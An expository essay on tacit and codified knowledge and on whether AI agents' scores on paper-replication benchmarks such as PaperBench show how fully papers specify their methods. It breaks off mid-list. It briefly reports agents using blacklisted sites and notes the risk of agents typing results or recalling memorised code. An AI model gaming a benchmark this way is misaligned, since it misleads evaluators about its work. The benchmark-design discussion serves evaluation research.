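# AI agents replicating research papers as a measure of how codified a field is

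## Written and unwritten knowledge, and the idea of using an agent as the reader

Codified knowledge is written down well enough for a competent reader to act on it without contacting the people who produced it. Tacit knowledge is what a person also needs to do the work but can't find in the available documents. Every research field depends on both. A chemist follows a published protocol but also has a feel for when a reaction looks wrong, and a programmer reads a paper but also asks a friend in the authors' group which settings they really used. Sociologists and economists of science have long asked how much of a given field's knowledge is codified, but the answer is hard to quantify.

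Since 2024, AI researchers have built tests in which a language model that can run code and use a computer tries to reproduce the results of published papers. They built these tests to measure the models, but one could also use the scores as information about the papers. If a model that has had no contact with the authors can redo their work from the text, perhaps the text contained everything that mattered. In AI alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, the scores could help show which lines of work a newcomer could pick up from the publications alone.

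### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". *To Know is to Be* (Bartholomaei, 2005) retells his standard example, in which people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd but cannot explain in detail how they recognise it. However, a witness who could never have described a face can assemble a likeness of it when police provide stock pictures of noses and mouths. So some knowledge goes untold only because people lack the right tool to express it.

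Polanyi explained tacit knowledge in terms of attention. Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* illustrates the theory with a carpenter driving a nail, who attends to the nail and is aware of the hammer only as something that guides the hand. In an article for physicists, Polanyi concluded that people can say what a thing is when they attend to it directly, but are unsure or ignorant of the things they rely on while attending to something else. If he is right, experts are badly placed to write complete instructions, because they no longer notice the steps that experience has made automatic.

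He also made the stronger claim that no knowledge is wholly explicit. In his view, even an exact mathematical theory means nothing without a person whose judgement connects it to its subject. If he is right, no field can be completely codified. Codification is then a matter of degree, which depends on how much knowledge a reader has to bring and how many readers have it.

### The laser that nobody built from the literature

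The best-known field evidence comes from the sociologist Harry Collins, who followed several laboratories trying to build a TEA laser (Collins 1974, *The TEA Set*). A TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser is a carbon dioxide laser that works with gas at atmospheric pressure. It is hard to send an even electrical discharge through gas that dense, because the current tends to collapse into an arc. The solution was to fire the current across the axis of the laser in pulses too short for an arc to form. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, had a TEA laser running in early 1968 and announced it in early 1970, after two years of military secrecy.

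Building the laser was small-scale science. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could put together another in a few days. The laser also suited a study of how knowledge spreads, because it either worked or didn't, which left little room for argument over whether a laboratory had acquired the technique.

In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and interviewed their members at length. He later interviewed scientists at the North American laboratories where the technique had come from. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports. Several had tried, using what was by then a considerable literature. Apart from Origin, the laboratories that succeeded had learned by visiting one that already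 had a working laser, telephoning it, or exchanging staff. Of the twelve transfers that Collins mapped, four involved someone moving for a long stay. Respondents also twice described failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

The reasons varied, and one was that scientists deliberately withheld information. The universities saw each other as competitors, and their scientists answered a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

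But often the source laboratory did not know what mattered. A scientist at Origin realised, only because of his previous experience, that another group's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, which everyone at the time thought insignificant. The source laboratory also supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found the machining impossible, but another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The written account had conveyed a requirement for precision that the device did not have. Collins puts the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000.

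Collins conceded that his case, a new field with a lot of handiwork in it, was unusually good for his thesis. He also did not rule out a laboratory building the laser from print, because one might reinvent it without reading the journals; a British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind Origin with the more advanced version. The literature was also improving. One later article included scale drawings, photographs, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a special machining tool. But an American laboratory that set out to follow it telephoned the authors first, and after the call it decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium.

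### Relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge

The 1974 study treated all these obstacles as one. Collins had not heard of Polanyi when he wrote it, and a referee supplied the term "tacit knowledge". Decades later, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his 2010 book on the subject, Collins admitted that his earlier writings had conflated three types of tacit knowledge, and he distinguished them by the obstacle to writing the knowledge down.

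Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if someone put in the effort, according to the publisher's summary of Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. It stays tacit because someone is keeping a secret, or because an expert doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear. For example, Collins now counts much of what the laser's builders lacked as relational. Until someone makes the effort to describe it, a learner can't tell it from the deeper kinds of tacit knowledge, because the only way to get it is to spend time with the person who has it.

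Somatic tacit knowledge consists of things people can do with their bodies but cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. The nearest research case is in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), written before Collins had settled on these names. Physicists wanted to measure a sapphire crystal's "quality factor", which expresses how long it rings once set vibrating. No Western laboratory had come close to the values of up to 400 million that a Moscow group had reported about twenty years earlier. The method is to hang the crystal in a single loop of thread or wire, set it ringing in a vacuum and watch the vibration fade. If the suspension is slightly wrong, energy leaks into the thread and the reading is too low. A Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, hosted a Moscow physicist for another week, and then tried twenty suspensions over three weeks, all without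 success. In June 1999, after the physicist had returned for one more week of very long days, the group measured a value above 100 million.

Part of the secret was greasing the thread. According to an editorial in Nature, Western researchers struggled for years with various lubricants before they noticed that one of the Russians would sometimes run the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Once someone has noticed this trick, anyone can write it down, and that part of the knowledge is no longer tacit. The skill of hanging and adjusting the crystal is harder to describe in a methods section.

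Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living in one. Collins's example is a master baker. A machine can do much of the work, but judging how imperfect a loaf can be depends on what people accept. The laser study gives a research example in a passage about algebra. A competent person knows that x means the same thing in chalk as in print, that a capital X may mean something different, and that x may or may not mean the same thing from one equation to the next. Trying to write out all these rules produces a list of every past use of the symbol, which doesn't show what the next use will mean. Collins thought groups of scientists differ in this kind of understanding of what they may do with a symbol, a word or a piece of apparatus.

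The boundaries between the types are blurry. Taber (2013), reviewing the book, gives laboratory craft that spreads only when labs exchange staff as an example of collective knowledge, whereas Collins classes much of his own best example of such craft as relational. Collins says the three types usually occur together. He thinks people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that nobody can foresee how to do so for collective knowledge. Research that consists mostly of writing and running programs requires little manual skill, so the gaps to expect in its papers are details the authors could have written down but did not, and knowledge that everyone in the community takes for granted.

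### Codified for whom?

Cowan, David and Foray (2000) thought the idea of tacit knowledge had been taken too far, and in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* they offered what they called a sceptical economist's guide to it. Their central concept is the codebook. Kimble explains that a codebook is a kind of authorised dictionary that readers use to decode a document, and that some of the knowledge needed to use it may itself be tacit. A document is therefore codified only for readers who have the codebook. The same page may leave a second reader dependent on tacit knowledge and be gibberish to a third. For example, a machine-learning paper may give the optimiser as AdamW with a cosine schedule. Someone who trains neural networks would know what to type, while a historian would not know what the sentence was about.

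Cowan and colleagues also described the displaced codebook, which members of a research group know so well that they never consult or mention it unless a dispute breaks out. A visitor who sees no manual may conclude that the group relies on tacit knowledge, even though the knowledge is written down. Cowan and colleagues suspected that many studies reporting a crucial role for tacit knowledge had made this mistake. Their warning is fair, but it doesn't refute the laser study, because no codebook recorded the role of the transformer's inductance.

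For knowledge that people could put into words but have not, Cowan and colleagues treated codification as a choice that depends on costs and benefits. They set aside knowledge that nobody could ever put into words, which they considered uninteresting, at least to an economist.

Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, replied that this conflates knowledge about the world (know-what) with skill at doing things (know-how). They argued that people can rarely turn a whole body of knowledge into text without losing something, and that most knowledge worth having is a mixture of codified and tacit. They also disputed the assumption that more codification is always progress. Kimble reports Paul Duguid's further objection that a codebook is itself a document that readers need help to interpret. Either codebooks explain themselves, which is circular,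 or each needs another codebook to explain it, without end. In practice, the chain ends with a person who can interpret a codebook without needing another one.

These objections count against the hope that documents could one day be enough on their own, but they don't refute the point that whether a text is enough depends on who is reading it. So any claim that a field is well codified has to specify the reader, including what that reader has already learned.

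### Agents, scaffolds and two kinds of reproduction

The reader in the new proposal is an AI agent, which here means a language model that can run code, use tools and work through many steps towards a goal. A language model on its own only takes in text and produces more text. A scaffold turns it into an agent by giving it tools, memory and a working loop. This software sends the model a description of the task and the available tools. The model responds with an action, such as a command to open a file or run a program. The scaffold carries out the command and returns the output, including any error messages, which the model uses to choose its next action. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is finished or the time or money runs out. The same model can do noticeably better or worse in a different scaffold, so a score reflects both the model and the scaffold.

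Collins would not say that such a system has knowledge, because in his view machines do not share people's social life. The proposal does not depend on whether he is right, since it needs only the criterion he applied to the laboratories, which was whether what they built worked.

People use "reproduction" for two tasks that place very different demands on a document. Suppose a paper reports that a new training method raises a model's accuracy on a set of medical images from 80 to 85 per cent.

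Reproduction from code means obtaining the published result by running the authors' code on their data. The agent downloads the files, installs the right software versions, works out which script produces the figure of 85 per cent, runs it and checks the output. CORE-Bench is a benchmark of this kind. Many things can go wrong in the task, but the agent is given the method and doesn't have to reconstruct it. Released code packages the method in what Collins calls "turnkey" form, so that users no longer need the tacit knowledge that went into it. Collins lists this as one of several ways a difficult procedure becomes routine.

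Reproduction from the paper means rebuilding the method and obtaining the result without the authors' code. PaperBench, which sets this task, calls it replication. The agent has to write the program from a description in English and some equations. If the paper omits the image size or the training time, the agent has to choose a value itself. This kind of reproduction is closer to what the laser builders attempted with journal articles, and it bears most directly on how much a field has written down.

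### The proposed inference

The argument from an agent's success to the state of the literature runs as follows.

1. Choose a published paper with a definite result, so that success is as easy to recognise as a working laser.
2. Give an agent the text and nothing else from the authors: no code, no correspondence, no visit.
3. The agent has never worked in the authors' laboratory, and nobody there has shown it anything.
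4. The agent rebuilds the method and obtains the result.
5. Since the agent had no contact with the authors, the text must have sufficed, for a reader of that kind.
6. Repeat this over many papers from one field. The higher the success rate, the more of the field's knowledge is codified.

A low success rate would, by the same reasoning, point to knowledge that the field's authors have kept in their heads.

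Using an agent as the reader is attractive mainly because the experimenter controls what it receives. Collins had to reconstruct from interviews who had told what to whom, and he could not make a laboratory that had already learned from a visit start again from the journal article. The same agent can attempt the same paper from the abstract alone, then from the full text, then with the code, starting afresh each time. The differences between the scores should indicate how much each addition helped. It is also practical to do this for hundreds of papers, whereas Collins studied one device and about a dozen laboratories.

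### Why it matters for alignment agendas

An alignment agenda is a line of research on making AI systems behave as intended, with its own questions, methods and publications. Many agendas depend on a small number of people, and the work can stop when those people change jobs, their employer reorganises or a funder loses interest. Someone who wants to resume it five years later can do so only if enough of it was written down. Among the laser builders, only laboratories that had built a working laser could pass the skill on. Once an agenda's practitioners have all left, a newcomer has their articles but nobody to learn the skill from.

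The published literature is probably incomplete. Scientists often publish to establish that they have done something, as Collins found with the early laser articles, and explaining how to do it is extra work that earns little credit. That work is also hardest in young fields. Kimble points out that keeping a codebook in order is particularly troublesome when the activity is new and its terms have not yet settled, which describes most alignment research fairly well. Funders and research managers could use a measure of which agendas a newcomer could take up from the publications to decide where to pay for better documentation while the people who could write it are still around.

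Four agendas show the range. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the internals of a trained neural network to work out what computations it performs, and try to describe them in terms people can follow and check. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways people can supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful to check unaided, often with help from other AI systems. Researchers who build model organisms of misalignment deliberately train models to have a particular fault, such as deceiving their users, to study how it arises and whether proposed remedies remove it. Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what it means for something to pursue goals and how such a thing would reason about the world and itself.

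## PaperBench: rebuilding machine-learning results from the paper alone

OpenAI built PaperBench to measure how well AI agents can do machine-learning research on their own, since agents that can do this might speed up AI development so much that people could not manage the risks. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave agents 20 recent papers and asked them to write the code from scratch, run the experiments and obtain the published results.

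### What the agent receives and what it hands in

The papers were all Spotlight or Oral papers, which the conference selects for special attention, at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They cover 12 topics, including robustness, probabilistic methods and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Starace and colleagues excluded theory papers, papers that needed several machines or new human participants, and papers that depended on closed models such as GPT-4. They also excluded papers that didn't give enough detail to replicate. They then approached 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help.

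An attempt at one paper runs as follows.

1. The agent starts work on a computer with one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip used to train neural networks. It has the paper, a page of instructions and an addendum, a file of clarifications from the paper's authors.
2. The agent may browse the web and download software, datasets and published models. It may not look at the authors' code or at anyone else's replication, and each paper has a blacklist of forbidden sites. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for these addresses and gave a score of zero to 10 of their 646 runs.
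3. The agent writes a complete set of programs, including a script called `reproduce.sh` that runs all the others and regenerates the results. It has to work out from the paper which results matter, because it never sees the marking scheme.
4. When the agent stops or its time runs out (after 12 hours in the main 2025 experiment), the evaluators copy its work to a clean machine and run the script there. This lets them tell results the code really produces from numbers the agent merely typed into a file.
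5. A second language model, the judge, grades the programs and the output of the fresh run.

Under the instructions, an agent gets credit for results that match the paper's general trends within a reasonable margin, even if the exact numbers differ. Experiments that appear only in an appendix don't count.

### A tree of 8,316 requirements

Collins could ask whether a laser worked, but a machine-learning paper usually reports dozens of results, and an agent may get only some of them right. PaperBench therefore awards partial credit through a rubric, a weighted list of requirements arranged as a tree. The top level is the statement that the paper has been reproduced. The levels below divide this into the main contributions, then the parts of each contribution, and so on down to requirements an expert can check in under 15 minutes. For example, one requirement is that a program sort a reward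 signal into 32 bins in a particular way. OpenAI's engineers wrote each rubric with one of the paper's authors over several weeks, and the 20 rubrics contain 8,316 bottom-level requirements.

The requirements come in three types:

- Code Development (3,674 requirements): the agent has written what looks like correct code for some part of the method.
- Execution (4,076): the script actually ran that part during the fresh run.
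- Result Match (566): the output agrees with a particular finding in the paper.

The judge marks each bottom-level requirement as met (1) or not met (0). Each higher entry's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the top entry's score is the agent's score for the paper.

Take the invented paper from the previous section, in which a new training method raises accuracy on medical images from 80 to 85 per cent. Suppose an agent writes most of the code and trains a model with the old method, but its program crashes when it tries the new one. A small rubric might look like this:

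- Method (weight 2)
  - correct code for the new training method (weight 3): met
  - learning rate set as in the paper (weight 1): not met
- Experiments (weight 1)
  - old method trained and tested (weight 1): met
  - new method trained and tested (weight 1): not met
- Result: the new method wins by about five points (weight 1): not met

The method branch scores (3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.75, the experiments branch scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, and the result scores 0. The whole attempt therefore scores

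(2 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.50,

or 50 per cent, although the agent never obtained the paper's finding. A PaperBench score of 50 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the agent reproduced half of a paper's results. In terms of the laser study, the builders would be earning marks for a well-made set of electrodes.

### How reliable is the judge?

PaperBench uses a language model to grade attempts because experts took tens of hours to grade one by hand. For each requirement, the model receives the paper, the addendum, nearby parts of the rubric and the relevant files, then decides whether the attempt meets the requirement and explains why.

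Starace and colleagues tested several candidate judges by comparing their verdicts with human grades for every requirement in partial replications of five papers. The judge they chose, OpenAI's o3-mini, had an F1 score of 0.83, against 0.49 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of requirements passed by the judge that are really met with the share of met requirements that the judge passes, and a perfect score is 1. The judge did best on Result Match requirements (0.94) and worst on Code Development (0.72), presumably because comparing two numbers is easier than telling whether a program is correct by reading it.

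That level of accuracy is good enough to tell a weak agent from a strong one, but much less suited to deciding whether a particular paper left out a particular detail.

### The 2025 results

In the main experiment, each model attempted each paper three times using a simple scaffold called BasicAgent. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score, at 21.0 per cent. OpenAI's o1 averaged 13.2 per cent, and the other four models scored between 2.6 and 6.0 per cent.

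Most of the models often stopped early, with output saying that they had finished or had hit a problem they couldn't solve. Starace and colleagues therefore tried a second scaffold, IterativeAgent, which removed the option of stopping and prompted the model to take one small step at a time. This raised o1's score from 13.2 to 24.4 per cent but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to 16.1 per cent.

PaperBench also recruited eight people who had, or were studying for, a PhD in machine learning. Three people independently tried to replicate each of four papers, and after a week only the best of the three attempts continued. On the three papers with complete data, the best attempts scored an average of 41.4 per cent after 48 hours, compared with 26.6 per cent for o1. The agent led at first, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. The participants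 could use AI assistants, and each worked on a paper they felt confident about, so this was a favourable test of what skilled readers can do.

Scores varied enormously by type of requirement:

| Average score, per cent | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| o1, BasicAgent | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
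| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Best human attempts (three papers) | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

Agents in 2025 earned nearly all their marks for code that looked right and almost none for results. Their reproduction scripts ran for an average of five and a half minutes, which is hardly enough to train anything substantial. Even the PhDs matched only 8.9 per cent of the results. They had one GPU and 48 hours and may have run out of time, so their score doesn't show that over 90 per cent of these papers' findings depend on unwritten knowledge.

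OpenAI also released a variant called PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips the fresh run and grades only the Code Development requirements. In the invented example, the same attempt would score 75 per cent on Code-Dev, because only the method branch would count. On the real papers, o1 with IterativeAgent scored 43.4 per cent. Code-Dev is popular because agents don't need a GPU and grading a paper costs about $10 instead of $66. But it is a rough substitute for the full benchmark, since o1's scores on the two had a correlation of only 0.48 across papers, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 means no relationship.

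### Later scores on the same papers

In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team reported a PaperBench score of 93.0 per cent for its model Qwen3.8-Max. The team ran only Code-Dev, using BasicAgent, a 12-hour limit and Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. The score should therefore be compared with o1's 43.4 per cent on Code-Dev, not with the 21.0 per cent of April 2025. This makes the improvement a little over twofold rather than more than fourfold, and even this comparison involves a different scaffold and judge.

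The scores in Qwen's table are easier to compare, because Qwen scored all the models in the same way. Its previous model, Qwen3.7-Max, scored 64.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.3 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.5.

Scores on the full benchmark have risen much less. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on all 20 papers, with a 24-hour limit and GPT-5.4 as the judge. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 29.5 per cent in Codex, the company's coding scaffold. GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, achieved the best score, 33.7 per cent, in a scaffold called AiScientist. This scaffold divides the work among specialised agents, which record their plans, experiments and failures in shared files so that later agents can continue their work. GLM-5 scored only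 22.6 per cent in BasicAgent.

| Date | Model and scaffold | Variant | Judge | Score, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | Full | o3-mini | 21.0 |
| April 2025 | o1, IterativeAgent | Full | o3-mini | 24.4 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, Codex | Full | GPT-5.4 | 29.5 |
| April 2026 | GLM-5, AiScientist | Full | GPT-5.4 | 33.7 |
| April 2025 | o1, IterativeAgent | Code-Dev | o3-mini | 43.4 |
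| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max, BasicAgent | Code-Dev | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0 |

The two sets of 2026 scores are hard to reconcile. Judging by o1's results, code requirements carry a little over half the weight in the full benchmark, so an agent that met 90 per cent of them would score about 50 per cent before running any experiments. Yet GPT-5.5 scored 29.5 per cent. The models at the top of Qwen's table are newer, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Perhaps GPT-5.4 is a stricter judge than Claude Opus 4.6, or agents write less complete code when they also have to get it running. Either way, a PaperBench score is hard to interpret without knowing the variant, the judge and the time limit.

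Other published figures are also hard to compare. For its GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI used a subset of ten papers that need little external data, and allowed one attempt and no browsing. On that version, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored one percentage point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the company's best model at the time. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a "lite" subset of Code-Dev with a one-hour limit. The *PaperBench* page on LLM Stats, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists 63.5 per cent for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. That is probably a Code-Dev score too, because it is far above anything Chen and colleagues found on the full benchmark.

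### Why a score is not a reading of the text

Scores have more than doubled on PaperBench Code-Dev and risen by between a third and 60 per cent on the full benchmark, depending on which 2025 result one starts from, even though the 20 papers have not changed since 2024. If PaperBench measured how much of the necessary knowledge the papers contain, every competent agent would get roughly the same score, and that score would stay the same from year to year.

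The judges changed as well, but scores also varied widely in the original 2025 experiment, where the judge was held fixed. Six models read the same papers in the same scaffold, with the same time limit, and scored from 2.6 to 21.0 per cent. OpenAI also nearly doubled o1's score by moving it to a scaffold that wouldn't let it stop early. The papers were no better codified in one run than in another, so these differences must have come from the models and the scaffolds.

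This undermines the previous section's inference much more for low scores than for high ones. A low score is very weak evidence that a paper left something out. In 2025 o1 scored 43.4 per cent on Code-Dev, but sixteen months later agents met nearly all the same requirements. Most of what o1 missed was therefore either in the documents all along or something a better-informed reader could supply.

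A high score is more informative, because it shows that the paper's text was enough for that agent, but it doesn't show how much the agent already knew. Newer agents may have what Cowan and colleagues would call a bigger codebook, meaning that they know more about standard practice in machine learning and can fill in a missing setting with the usual value. Starace and colleagues also warned that future models might have learned the authors' published code in training, and so could score higher without working anything out from the paper.

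One cannot treat the missing 7 per cent of Qwen3.8-Max's score as the part of the method that the papers fail to convey, because grading errors could account for it. The 2025 judge was wrong on more than 7 per cent of code requirements, and Qwen's model card does not report a comparable check of Claude Opus 4.6's grading against human graders.

### Do the same papers do well with every agent?

PaperBench may still be useful for studying papers, even if absolute scores depend on the agent. If one agent attempts all 20 papers under the same conditions, its abilities stay constant, so differences between the papers' scores might reflect how well the papers are written. Different agents may also rank the papers in much the same order, just as a hard exam and an easy exam may rank students similarly despite giving different marks.

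If this is right, different agents should rank the papers similarly. The published scores make it possible to check. Here are eight of the 20 papers, with scores on the full benchmark in per cent:

| Paper | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent (2025) | o1, IterativeAgent (2025) | GPT-5.5, Codex (2026) | GLM-5, AiScientist (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Neural Score Estimation | 41.4 | 46.6 | 41.7 | 49.3 |
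| Sample-specific Masks | 30.9 | 45.2 | 57.1 | 44.1 |
| Batch and Match | 25.2 | 38.3 | 56.7 | 61.1 |
| All-in-one Simulation-based Inference | 24.8 | 14.8 | 52.9 | 49.5 |
| What Will My Model Forget? | 29.7 | 21.2 | 9.4 | 30.8 |
| Functional Reward Encodings | 22.7 | 31.3 | 14.1 | 29.0 |
| RICE | 19.8 | 14.3 | 7.9 | 10.2 |
| Fine-tuning RL Models | 9.3 | 9.8 | 1.5 | 8.3 |

Some papers are consistently easy or hard. Sequential Neural Score Estimation, a method for statistical inference, scores above 40 per cent with all four agents, while the paper on fine-tuning reinforcement-learning models stays below 10 per cent. Other papers rank very differently depending on the agent. All-in-one Simulation-based Inference was 17th out of 20 for o1 and third for GPT-5.5. What Will My Model Forget? was third for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 18th for GPT-5.5, although both agents read the same text.

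Across all 20 papers, the two 2026 agents' scores correlate strongly, at 0.81. GPT-5.5's scores correlate less with those of the two 2025 agents, at 0.55 for o1 and 0.43 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 2025 agents' scores also correlate only moderately with each other, at 0.56, even though the same judge graded both. A correlation of 0.55 means that one agent's scores account for about 30 per cent of the variation in the other's.

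Chance explains some of the disagreement. On a paper about training neural networks to solve physics equations, for instance, o1's three runs scored 21.4, 0 and 28.9 per cent. But averaging three runs removes much of this noise, and the spread between runs suggests that chance accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation in o1's average scores across papers. The rest of the disagreement presumably comes from differences in what the agents are good at and, in comparisons between years, from the change of judge.

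The reply is partly right. Some papers are easier or harder for most agents, so we can partly predict one agent's ranking from another's. But the stable part of the ranking may have nothing to do with how the papers are written.

The papers' subject matter is another possible explanation for the differences in their scores. Four of the 20 papers are about deep reinforcement learning. GPT-5.5 averaged 10.4 per cent on them and 34.2 per cent on the other 16, while GLM-5 in AiScientist averaged 19.8 and 37.2 per cent. On the three papers about probabilistic methods, both agents averaged over 50 per cent. Reinforcement learning usually requires long training runs in simulated environments and is notoriously unstable, whereas researchers can often test a statistical method on small artificial problems in minutes. An agent with one GPU and a day to work could therefore score poorly on a reinforcement-learning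 paper even if the paper described every setting perfectly.

The rubrics also differ in their share of code requirements. For *What Will My Model Forget?*, 872 of the 921 requirements concern code. For a paper on adapting image generators, only 55 of 172 do, and another 71 require matching results, which agents hardly ever manage. The requirements' weights affect the score more than their number, but an agent will generally score higher on a rubric that gives most of its weight to code than on one that gives most of it to results.

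An agent must also be of intermediate ability to be useful for ranking papers, because one that is too weak fails on all of them and one that is too strong passes on all of them. In BasicAgent, for example, o3-mini scored below 10 per cent on all 20 papers. Several models score around 90 per cent on Code-Dev, so that variant is close to saturation, the point at which scores are too high to separate the agents or the papers.

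Linking the ranking to the quality of the writing therefore requires a separate measure of what each paper states and an allowance for how expensive and fiddly its experiments are.

### What the addendum does to "the paper alone"

The proposed inference requires that the agent get nothing from the authors except the text. PaperBench doesn't meet this condition, because every agent also receives an addendum. While drafting a rubric, OpenAI's engineers asked the paper's author about anything ambiguous in the methods or results, and they put the answers in this file. The American laser builders who telephoned an article's authors before following it had the same kind of help.

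A successful attempt on PaperBench therefore shows that the paper, the author's answers in the addendum and whatever the agent found online were together enough. It is weaker evidence that the paper alone was enough. Starace and colleagues report no runs without the addendum, so their results don't show how much it raises scores. The addendum may add almost nothing for some papers, but it may also supply a setting that another paper's method needs to work.

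OpenAI started with papers that ICML had singled out, removed those that seemed to lack detail, and kept those whose authors were willing to work on a rubric. These papers are probably better documented than the average machine-learning paper, so even a perfect score on all 20 would be weak evidence about the field as a whole.

But the authors' involvement can also lower scores. An author who helps write a rubric knows what the original experiment did, and may approve a requirement that neither the paper nor the addendum states. Some papers also have a second addendum that only the judge sees. An agent can then lose marks for failing to guess a requirement it was never given. This is a specification gap, meaning a requirement that the paper states only partly or not at all.

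The addenda themselves could be useful evidence, because each clarification answers a question that two engineers still had after reading the paper carefully. Running the same agents with and without the addenda would show how much these clarifications matter. The runs without them would also more closely match the situation of someone taking up an abandoned alignment agenda.

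## What papers leave out, and how much of it agents recover

A PaperBench score reflects both what a paper states and what the agent adds. One can measure the paper's contribution alone by comparing its text with a list of everything a reproduction needs. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, using PaperBench's rubrics as the list. They argue that authors write in enough detail to convince a reviewer, which is less than an agent needs to redo the work.

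### Checking each requirement against the text

A language model compared each bottom-level requirement with the paper and labeled the requirement "sufficient" if the text fully specified what was needed, "partial" if it left out key details and "absent" if it didn't address the requirement. For the invented medical-imaging paper, a requirement might be to train for 50 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.001 (the learning rate controls how much each training step changes the network). The label would be "sufficient" if the paper gave both numbers, "partial" if it gave only one and "absent" if it gave neither.

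| Type of requirement | Number | Sufficient, per cent | Partial, per cent | Absent, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Development | 3,942 | 37.3 | 54.9 | 7.8 |
| Execution | 4,355 | 50.5 | 47.9 | 1.6 |
| Result Match | 624 | 60.6 | 36.9 | 2.6 |
| All | 8,921 | 45.4 | 50.2 | 4.4 |

The papers fully specified fewer than half of the requirements and entirely omitted fewer than one in twenty. They described most of the others only in part. They specified code requirements least well, and an agent needs those to write the program. A few bad papers can't explain the result, since the median paper fully specified 45.3 per cent of its requirements. The median is a useful check because the rubrics vary so much in length. One paper on neural networks that solve physics equations contributes 1,273 requirements, a seventh of the total, and many of them are for the same training run at different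 settings.

Liu and colleagues' count covers all 23 papers in PaperBench's public release, three more than the benchmark itself. They identify two of the extra papers as development papers from a workshop and don't explain the third. The three papers add 605 requirements to the benchmark's original 8,316. However those 605 were labelled, the fully specified share of the original requirements must be between 41 and 49 per cent.

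The labels are less certain. The model had to cite a passage to support each one, which makes them easy to check, but Liu and colleagues don't describe any comparison with human readers. Only 64 per cent of the labels are high-confidence. The model also worked from extracts, so it could have missed a setting in an appendix and marked the paper down unfairly. A machine-learning researcher could probably check a few hundred randomly chosen labels in a week or two. Until someone does, it is safer to read 45.4 per cent as "roughly half".

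### What kinds of detail are missing

Whenever the model labelled a requirement partial or absent, it also tagged the kind of gap, using two tags per requirement on average.

| Kind of gap | Share of all gaps, per cent |
|---|---|
| Missing hyperparameter | 26.2 |
| Vague description | 21.9 |
| Cross-reference only | 13.4 |
| Missing code detail | 10.9 |
| Missing detail about a baseline (a method used for comparison) | 10.8 |
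| Missing web address | 5.5 |
| Shown only in a figure | 5.1 |
| Ambiguous specification | 4.1 |
| Implicit assumption | 1.5 |

A hyperparameter is a setting that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate. The authors could have added nearly everything in the table to an appendix if they had thought of it. Very little of it seems to be knowledge that people can gain only by being part of a research community, and implicit assumptions account for just 1.5 per cent of the gaps. But a rubric is poor at finding implicit assumptions, because its writers could list only the requirements they noticed.

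Some of these gaps don't reflect missing knowledge. If a paper only points to another source, or shows a value only in a figure, a reader can presumably find the information there. Those two categories make up 18.5 per cent of the gaps. Anyone who knows the name of a public dataset can usually find it too, although the papers fully specified only 5.4 per cent of the requirements about obtaining datasets, and none consistently gave download addresses, preparation scripts or file formats. Many hyperparameters also have a customary value that a practitioner would try first.

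*IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a less demanding standard. It calls a method description codification-ready if a competent person or agent could build a faithful first version from it without unsupported assumptions about the core of the method. A description fails if two competent people could build materially different methods from it and had no evidence of which one the authors meant. A codification-ready description may leave out random seeds, hardware and conventional settings, so many of the missing hyperparameters in the PaperBench audit would not count against a paper.

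Ma and colleagues collected 163 real gaps from reproducibility reports and from questions that users had posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They made another 497 by taking a complete description and altering one detail. Human reviewers checked both sets. The gaps fall into three types, which divide into ten categories:

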